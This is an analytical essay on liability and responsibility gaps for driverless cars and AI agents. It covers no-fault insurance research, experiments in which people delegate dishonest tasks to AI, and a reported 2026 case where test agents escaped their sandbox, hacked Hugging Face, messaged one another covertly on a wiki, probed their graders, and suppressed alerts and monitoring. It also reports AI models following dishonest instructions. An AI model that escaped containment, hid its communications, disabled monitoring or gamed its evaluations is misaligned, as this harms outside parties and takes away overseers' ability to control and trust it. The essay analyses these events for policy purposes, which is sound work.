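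In the invented city described earlier, human drivers kill 100 people a year and are at fault for 70 of those deaths, while a driverless fleet would kill 40. Suppose each death is a loss of $10 million. A strictly liable fleet would pay $400 million a year, and human drivers would pay $700 million if they had to pay in full for those 70 deaths. So strict liability does not put the fleet at a disadvantage, as long as human drivers also pay what they owe.

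In practice, drivers often can't pay full compensation for the deaths they cause. Suppose most drivers have few assets and limited insurance, and families recover only $1 million on average for each of the 70 deaths. Human drivers then pay $70 million in total. The fleet would owe $330 million more than that, even though it would save 60 lives a year. If that cost kept the fleet out of the city, the liability rule would make people less safe.

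Reducing the fleet's liability would remove this disadvantage, but it would also give the company less reason to prevent the remaining 40 deaths. The city could instead require human drivers to carry more insurance, or it could pay the company a fixed subsidy for every mile its cars drive in place of a human driver. Because the subsidy would be the same whether or not a car crashed, the company would still save $10 million by preventing a death.

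## Evidence on whether less liability means less care

The accident model implies that people take less care when they pay for less of the harm they cause, but it cannot show how much less. Most measurements of this effect come from driving, because some American states and Canadian provinces removed part of drivers' liability while others kept it.

### No-fault motor insurance

Under no-fault motor insurance, injured people claim their medical costs and lost wages from their own insurers, and can sue the other driver only if their injuries are serious enough. Massachusetts introduced the first American scheme in 1971, and 16 states had one by 1975. According to the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton, about 70 per cent of accident victims in no-fault states could not sue.

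Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001), in *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, compared all the states from 1968 to 1994 and found that no-fault increased deaths. They allowed for other differences between states and for the possibility that states adopted no-fault because they already had many accidents. An earlier version, reported by Knowledge at Wharton, used data from 1982 to 1994 and put death rates under no-fault between 5.5 and 9.9 per cent higher than they would have been under ordinary liability. The unadjusted rate of fatal accidents in that period was about 15 per cent lower in no-fault states than elsewhere, but people in the other states drove faster, drank more and covered more miles on dangerous rural roads.

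Cohen and Dehejia (2003) point out in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* that most states that introduced no-fault made insurance compulsory at the same time, so earlier studies had measured the two changes together. They compared no-fault states with states that had only made insurance compulsory, using data from 1970 to 1998 and controlling for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes in each year. They estimated that no-fault increased deaths by about 6 per cent, or 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year if applied to the whole country. Deaths also rose more where the law made it harder to sue. But when they looked only at a four-year window around each change in the law, the increase was smaller and could have been due to chance.

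Elisabeth Landes found in 1982 that no-fault car insurance increased traffic deaths, but Paul Zador and Adrian Lund repeated her analysis with more years of data and found the opposite. At least two other teams found no significant effect. Research on trends from 1967 to 1989 also found no evidence that no-fault increased deaths in the 16 states that had adopted it.

We would expect some of this disagreement if the true effect is small. A study with a margin of error of eight percentage points either way will usually fail to detect a real increase of 6 per cent. But that cannot easily explain Zador and Lund's result, and the estimates clearly depend on which states and years researchers include. An increase of about 5 per cent is plausible but not settled.

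American no-fault schemes can affect deaths even though they still allow lawsuits over the most serious injuries, probably because the same habits, such as speeding, cause both minor and fatal crashes. Quebec and Manitoba went further and barred lawsuits however badly someone was hurt. Ghazal (2008), in *Three Essays on Insurance*, compared four Canadian provinces that had adopted no-fault with three that had kept ordinary liability. Fatal accidents rose by 6.29 per cent in Quebec and Manitoba and by 4.11 per cent in Saskatchewan, where victims with large enough losses could still sue. They did not change significantly in Ontario, where the right to sue depended on the type of injury. Four provinces are too few to establish a pattern, but removing all liability for injuries seems to have increased deaths by about as much as removing part of it did in the United States.

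Drivers may respond so little to losing liability because they could be killed themselves, and because the police can still charge them with dangerous driving. Most also had insurance before no-fault, so a lawsuit would have raised their premiums rather than cost them the full damages. None of this holds for a driverless taxi company that pays for its own accidents. Its managers are not in the car, and they can calculate what another month of testing would save. Without a regulator overseeing it, the company might respond to a loss of liability much more strongly than drivers did.

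Insurance can have a similar effect to no-fault. Cohen and Dehejia estimate that each one-percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers raises deaths by about 2 per cent, because newly insured drivers take less care. This estimate is less certain than the one for no-fault, since deaths did not clearly rise when states made insurance compulsory. But *On the Road Again*, a study of American states from 1982 to 2006, also found higher death rates when states required drivers to carry more cover.

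This is a drawback of requiring human drivers to carry more insurance so that they compete on equal terms with a strictly liable fleet. Victims would receive more compensation, but drivers might harm more people. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Cummins and his co-authors would keep no-fault insurance but make sure that drivers with bad records pay much higher premiums.

### Shielding manufacturers

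The vaccine injury programme shields American manufacturers from most lawsuits, but it is hard to infer the effect of liability from their safety record, because regulators must license every vaccine before it goes on sale and can withdraw it afterwards.

Small aircraft provide more informative evidence. Cessna stopped making small piston-engined aircraft in 1986 and blamed the cost of lawsuits. In 1994, Congress barred most claims against the manufacturer of a small aircraft once it is 18 years old, and Cessna resumed production two years later. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that aircraft became less likely to have an accident after they reached the age limit and the manufacturer's liability ended. They attribute this to owners and pilots taking more care once they could no longer expect the manufacturer to pay.

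This is good evidence that liability affects users as well as makers, but it is a poor argument for shielding AI developers. A company designing a new aircraft still faces 18 years of liability, so the law hardly weakens its reasons to design the aircraft well. Pilots can also protect themselves by inspecting an old aircraft more often or staying on the ground in bad weather. Pedestrians have no comparable way to make a driverless taxi safer. The 1994 law reflects this difference, since people injured on the ground can still sue the manufacturer, however old the aircraft is. The woman with the mirror is in the same position as these bystanders. A hospital that uses diagnostic software is more like the pilot because it can check the output, and it might check less if it expected the developer to pay for every mistake.

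### Handing a dishonest task to a machine

Most people would not cheat a stranger even if they were sure of escaping punishment, partly because they don't want to think of themselves as dishonest. The die-roll experiments in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* tested whether using a machine weakens this restraint. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point reported, so they could earn more by overreporting. One group reported the rolls themselves, while the other groups had a machine do it, each instructing it in a different way.

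The first experiment had 597 participants, who had no choice about delegating. In the second, with 801 participants, those offered a machine could report the rolls themselves instead. About half did, and the table leaves them out. The percentages are approximate and were very similar in both experiments.

| How the rolls were reported | People (first, second experiment) | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| By the participant | 152, 205 | 95% |
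| By a machine, with a rule for each number | 142, 104 | 75% |
| By a machine, trained on data the participant chose | 150, 103 | 50% |
| By a machine, with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 153, 99 | 15% |

People cheated most when they did not have to spell out the cheating. They could turn a dial towards profit and leave the details to the machine, but if they wrote a rule, they had to tell it, for example, to report a six when the die showed a two. The figure for the dial is somewhat misleading because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so a participant who stopped one notch away counted as a partial cheat. But the main results held when the researchers measured how much people had inflated their reports.

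Whether the agent is a machine seems to matter less than how vague the instructions are. In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI model. By their own description, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for people and those for machines. A fourth experiment used a game in which participants declared their earnings for a tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted human agents to declare 85 per cent of the money and machines 83 per cent.

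Human agents and AI models differed more in whether they followed the instructions. When a participant asked for complete dishonesty, human agents complied in roughly 25 to 40 per cent of cases, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models complied about 95 per cent of the time in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in the tax task. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the instructions reduced the models' compliance more than any general reminder about honesty did. Newer models have since replaced those tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rates may have changed. But a company loses a safeguard when it replaces subordinates who would refuse improper orders with software that obeys them.

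None of these people created a responsibility gap, since anyone who sets the dial to profit is responsible for the false reports. The experiments also did not vary liability, because participants faced no punishment in any condition. The results concern carelessness and dishonesty that people can hide from themselves. A manager who would never tell a driver to speed might tell a fleet's software to shorten journeys without asking how. To prevent this, a company could require her to write down what the software must not do, and keep a record of her instructions.

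The stakes were also tiny. The ten rolls added up to 35, so even a participant who claimed ten sixes gained only 25 cents by lying. People may be more careful when a false report could get them fired or injure someone else, but the temptation to lie is also greater when millions of dollars are at stake.

Other research suggests that the effect of delegation depends on the task. In a collective-risk dilemma, group members decide how much to contribute to avoiding a shared disaster. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that people behaved more cooperatively when they delegated this decision to machines. The same paper describes an earlier experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people could choose someone else to divide money for them, and tended to choose whoever would give the least away. So people can use human agents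 to avoid doing something unpleasant, much as the head of department did with her committee.

### Escaping punishment

Participants in Feier, Gogoll and Uhl's experiment were lenient towards people who delegated to machines. If courts and the public are as lenient, companies have a reason to automate the decisions most likely to hurt someone, even when the machine is no better at making them.

Courts can learn more than participants in an experiment, who usually know only what the experimenters tell them. A judge can order a company to produce its test results and internal messages, and *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* points out that machines may leave more evidence of what someone told them to do than human agents would. In real cases, Uber escaped prosecution over the death in Tempe, but the jury in the Benavides case chose to punish Tesla. Both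 cases involved a human driver who could be blamed, so neither shows how a jury would treat a company whose car had no driver.

### AI developers

No one seems to have measured whether AI developers spend less on safety when they face less liability. The most relevant laws, California's Assembly Bill 316 and the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, are too new to have produced much evidence.

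Even with more time, economists would find developers harder to study than drivers. There are only a few large developers, and they usually sell the same system everywhere. If a European law makes one of them test its model more thoroughly, its American customers benefit too, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. Safety spending is also hard to define, since a test that finds dangerous errors may help a company sell a better product.

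The companies that use these systems would be easier to study. Hospitals in different states may use the same diagnostic software under different liability rules, so researchers could compare how often their doctors check its output and how many errors reach patients. Insurers could compare taxi operators that run the same cars in the same way. Such studies would measure how much care users take. Helland and Tabarrok's results suggest that users' care can change in the opposite direction from the manufacturer's care.

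Until someone does this work, we have to judge the likely effect of a liability gap from the other pressures on each company to take care. A driverless taxi company has to satisfy regulators who can take its cars off the road, passengers who can choose another company and insurers who can raise its premiums. A company that sells software for refusing benefits claims may face almost none of these pressures. Its customer is a government agency that wants to save money. The people its software harms cannot go elsewhere and rarely have enough at stake to sue. Removing what little liability the company has could therefore do more damage than the motoring studies suggest.

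## From narrow systems to general agents

Software that drives taxis or checks benefits claims does one kind of job. A general agent pursues goals across many kinds of task with little supervision. If told to find the faults in a program, for example, it might write its own tools, search the internet and work with other agents. Critics of responsibility gaps worry that accepting them for cars or benefits decisions will make it normal to deploy general agents that nobody controls.

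Acceptance of responsibility gaps could spread from driverless cars to general agents in three ways. The reasons for accepting gaps in driving might apply equally well to general agents. Even if they don't, courts and legislators might treat driverless cars as a precedent. Or people might get used to machines failing without anyone having to answer for it.

### What makes a narrow gap tolerable

The case for letting driverless taxis operate despite a culpability gap relied on four facts about them, and general agents differ in each.

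| Condition | Driverless taxi | General agent |
|---|---|---|
| Limited setting | Mapped roads in a few cities | Any system it can reach through its tools or the internet |
| Measured failure rate | Crashes per million miles, compared with human drivers | Some counts of incidents, but no agreed measure of use |
| Bounded, insurable harm | Usually one crash at a time | Possibly many victims at once |
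| Power to withdraw it | A regulator can restrict or suspend the service | The developer may not know that anything is wrong |

A Waymo that enters a closed freeway lane is outside its proper setting, but it is still a car on a Californian road, so engineers can list most of what it might hit. An agent's setting is limited only by the barriers around it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

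We also have no failure rate for general agents to compare with that of other systems. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports California's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Without the number of tests, that could mean one test in ten or one in a million. Waymo's injury crashes are informative because we also know how far its cars drove. Agents can also interfere with their own tests. According to AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. If an agent can find out how it is graded, a good score is weak evidence that it is safe.

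Insurance works best when failures are independent. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 million loss in a year. The expected total is $10 million, and if the failures are independent, there is less than a 0.2 per cent chance that it will exceed $20 million. If the agents are instead copies of one another, with a 1 per cent chance that a shared fault makes them all fail, the expected loss is still $10 million, but the insurer owes $1 billion in the year the fault appears. Cars that run the same software can also share a fault, but agents can recruit one another as well, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

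Being able to switch a system off is of little use to a company that doesn't know it needs to. When California barred Waymo from its freeways in November, the company knew where its cars were and could keep them off. By contrast, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it days later.

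An agent might even have no one to switch it off. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be no responsible person. They suggest borrowing from maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when its owner is out of reach. A court could similarly seize an agent's funds or stop its software. This might close the compensation gap if the agent had enough money, but an agent, unlike a ship, might have copies in several countries. An agent with no owner would also fail List's condition for high-stakes use unless somebody agreed to represent it.

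Most of the arguments for accepting responsibility gaps in driving do not apply to general agents. The argument from lives saved requires an estimate of how much harm the system prevents. Simpson and Müller's argument requires a tolerance level and a way to check that the machine meets it. Danaher would delegate tragic choices only to systems that people have good reason to trust. Mainz and colleagues want to spare officials responsibility for wrongdoing. That reason also applies to general agents, but it cannot make an unsafe system acceptable.

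Matthias thought giving up learning machines was unrealistic because they were too useful, and people now say the same of general agents. Anyone who accepts responsibility gaps in driving merely because driverless cars are inevitable has no good answer to someone who says uncontrolled agents are inevitable too.

The four conditions apply to how people use a system, whatever its model can do. A company could let a general agent book its employees' travel, with a spending limit and no access to anything else. The company could count the agent's mistakes, insure against them and cancel its access in a minute. Used this way, the agent is close to a narrow system, and a responsibility gap might be tolerable for the same reasons as in driving.

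### A theorem about accountability

If responsibility gaps were unavoidable once agents became autonomous enough, a society could reject the gaps only by not using the agents. In *The Accountability Horizon*, a preprint from April 2026, Tibebu and Shemtaga claim to have proved something like this for groups in which people and AI agents influence one another in a loop. In one of their examples, a diagnostic program passes its results to a program that recommends treatments. A doctor reviews the recommendation, and her notes go back to the diagnostic program.

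They propose four requirements for dividing up responsibility for an outcome:

1. Only those who helped to cause the outcome bear any responsibility for it.
2. No one's share exceeds the probability that she could have given to that kind of outcome, knowing what she knew and what she was about to do.
3. At least one share is more than trivial.
4. The shares add up to 100 per cent.

They measure a machine's autonomy by multiplying two numbers. One is the probability that it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is the proportion of its beliefs that she cannot infer from her own. If these are 0.8 and 0.5, its autonomy is 0.4. The proof uses the least autonomous machine in the loop. If its autonomy is *a*, Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member of the loop could have foreseen certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − *a*. By the second requirement, no one can then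 bear a larger share than that. Only the *n* members of the loop helped to cause these outcomes, so their shares add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*). This is less than 1 whenever

*a* > 1 − 1/*n*

For a loop of three, the threshold is two-thirds. If *a* is 0.7, each member can bear at most 30 per cent of the responsibility, which leaves 10 per cent that no one can bear. Better audits would not help unless they also made the machines more predictable or less independent.

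The proof assumes that each machine acts on a mixture of a policy that follows human wishes and a policy of its own. It also assumes that the group members' effects on one another settle into a single stable pattern, and that those who help cause an outcome are the same ones who had some ability to foresee it.

Even if the proof is correct, its scope is limited. It does not apply where influence runs only one way, as when officials review an AI system's drafts and the system never responds to what they decide. Tibebu and Shemtaga's hospital example has an autonomy of 0.175 and their trading example 0.621, both below the threshold. Only a more autonomous trading system, which they imagine for the near future, exceeds it. They also ran simulations with 3,000 randomly generated groups, but they acknowledge that these only check that the mathematics is consistent. They say the impossibility would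 disappear if it were enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome, and that it might disappear if coalitions could bear responsibility. These alternatives are not unusual, since courts already hold companies liable for what many employees did together.

The second requirement has a more basic problem. Suppose a drunk driver has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing someone on her way home, and she does. Under this requirement, she can bear at most 0.1 per cent of the responsibility for the death, though almost everyone would say she was fully responsible. The requirement makes it impossible to allocate responsibility for nearly any rare accident, with or without AI. Tibebu and Shemtaga say a legitimate division always exists below their threshold, but to show this they assume that the members' probabilities add up to at least 100 per cent, which is rarely true of accidents.

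They also let machines bear some of the responsibility. In a loop of one doctor and two programs, each with an autonomy of 0.5, the doctor can bear at most half, and the programs must bear the rest. This is a success by the theorem's standard, because 0.5 is below the threshold. Anyone who thinks programs cannot be responsible for anything would call it a gap. The theorem therefore doesn't show that general agents make gaps inevitable, and its threshold doesn't mark where gaps begin.

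### What happened in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. The agents had been taking a test of hacking skills with some of their usual safeguards reduced. Researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, later had six days of access to limited records at OpenAI. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that they found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, although the agents were not supposed to communicate.

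The reported damage was modest. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* says the agents accessed five customer datasets, and that Hugging Face found no effect on its other models, applications or software packages. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company had neither the time nor the resources for a legal fight and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. The customers whose data the agents accessed are in a much weaker position to bargain than Hugging Face.

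California's complaint says that OpenAI's agents also entered foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information, and gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems. Soon after the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had accessed outside networks during internal evaluations, though CBS News describes these incidents as apparently smaller. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Anthropic asked METR to help it understand what had happened.

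OpenAI's explanation changed. At first it said that two of its most capable models were responsible, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that two days later its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account, in which the models had acted against the goals of their assigned tasks. According to NPR, the company also admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

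That admission matters more than the agents' motives. OpenAI has described the attack as evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". This is true, but nobody directs most accidents, and people can still be to blame for them. A company that tests hacking agents with fewer safeguards than usual has an obvious reason to watch them closely. If California's allegations are right, careless people made the attack possible, so there was no true culpability gap. AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter generally sceptical of predictions of AI catastrophe, also concludes that known methods of control would have prevented the attack.

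OpenAI's answers are harder to assess. Publishing a technical report and admitting outside researchers narrowed the answerability gap. But SGGP reports that the company has made public only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it acknowledged. California says OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public statements and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the Attorney General. Either way, much of the missing information seems to be something the company has and could disclose, rather than something no one can explain.

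### Driverless cars as a precedent

Both sides of the dispute over OpenAI compare AI to cars. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes an essay in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compared AI safeguards to better roads, seat belts and traffic laws. They wrote that these measures made driving safe enough for widespread use without stopping people from driving. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, draws the opposite lesson, saying that nobody may build or test something that can hurt people without proper safeguards, "whether it's a car or a toy".

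Bonta's version is closer to how the law treats driverless cars. Legislators who accepted a culpability gap for the cars' users generally also gave someone else a duty. Britain, for example, protects the person in the driving seat but makes an insurer pay the victim and a company answer for how the car drives. Copying the protection without the duties would be dangerous. California came close to doing this in an early version of Senate Bill 813, before legislators removed the bill's immunity for certified AI models.

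Two lawsuits in San Francisco Superior Court could set a direct precedent for agents. At the end of September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Infobae's *Una ONG demandó a OpenAI* (2026) reports that experts told CNBC this was the first public case seeking to hold a developer responsible for an incident caused by systems acting on their own. LASST wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems, and says that developers cannot escape the consequences just by claiming "the AI did it". OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit" in ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

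LASST has two difficulties. The agents did not attack it, so it has to rely on the staff time it spent explaining the incident to regulators and the public. It also accuses OpenAI of breaking a Californian law against knowingly accessing computers without permission, but a critic quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* points out that hacking is an offence only if done knowingly, and OpenAI may not have meant to attack Hugging Face. The law may therefore contain something like a responsibility gap, because a person who did what the agents did would plainly have broken it, but perhaps no one at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing.

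California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, mostly avoids this problem by focusing on the company's own decisions. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses and without proper oversight. It accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. These are allegations, and the court has not ruled on either lawsuit. If California wins, the case will set a precedent that developers are responsible for agents they fail to contain. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues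 OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

A defeat for California would not necessarily set the opposite precedent. The court might find that OpenAI took reasonable care, or that public nuisance is the wrong kind of claim. It would be more worrying if a court excused a company from responsibility for an agent's actions because nobody ordered them. Assembly Bill 316 should make that less likely, since it stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

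### Getting used to failure

People can come to accept something dangerous without any argument or precedent. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets were supposed to contain hot gas. After a flight in 1981, engineers found that the gas had damaged a seal, which the design did not allow for. They studied the damage, decided the safety margin was large enough and kept flying. More damage followed on later flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more normal. Vaughan concluded that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, but that their idea of an acceptable risk had changed.

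Some of what happened at OpenAI fits this pattern. California alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. Vaughan's idea of normalisation covers warnings the company ignored because earlier ones had come to nothing, but not warnings it never saw. OpenAI did miss some. CBS News reports that its agents had been leaving messages for one another on an obscure German wiki since May, about 18,000 of them, and that outside researchers discovered them months later.

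The company's first reaction to the attack is more telling. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that Altman was in Washington that week, pressing for the quick release of a model that had taken part in the attack. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the incident was new and asks why this one got people's attention. If little was new, earlier warnings had drawn little response. In November, OpenAI's spokesperson complained that California had singled out the company over a challenge every major laboratory had identified. NASA's engineers might have made a similar argument, since damaged seals were also a known problem.

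But OpenAI has also done things that a company used to such failures would be unlikely to do. It paused some of its training for two weeks in August, as it says in *Path to Astra* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported in September that an agent had again got around the company's internet controls, and that OpenAI had paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The same month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October, because of security concerns. Such delays are expensive when rivals are releasing new models every few weeks.

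People outside the company have also taken the failures seriously. In August a coalition of state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI be more open about the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. AI as Normal Technology calls the public reaction fierce given how small the harm was, and admits it was too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, however, argued soon after the attack that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what it implied.

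Public anger is weak evidence about habits inside a company, because normalisation can happen out of public view. Few people outside NASA and its contractors knew about the seals before 1986. The pauses are better evidence, but they cover only a few months, while NASA's standards slipped over several years. The failures have also continued. According to the Associated Press, the complaint says OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Shorter pauses and briefer reports after later incidents of this kind would suggest that the company was getting used to them.

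Nothing in the record suggests that accepting gaps for driverless cars contributed to any of this. California blames a culture at OpenAI that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. In one respect, the treatment of cars was the opposite of normalisation, because California's regulator took Waymo off the freeways after incidents that hurt no one, whereas NASA had treated damage without a disaster as a reason to keep flying. The regulator could act at once because Waymo needed its permission to operate. California had to go to court to restrain OpenAI, and did so four months after the attack. The major AI companies have since signed a non-binding agreement with the White House to develop AI responsibly.
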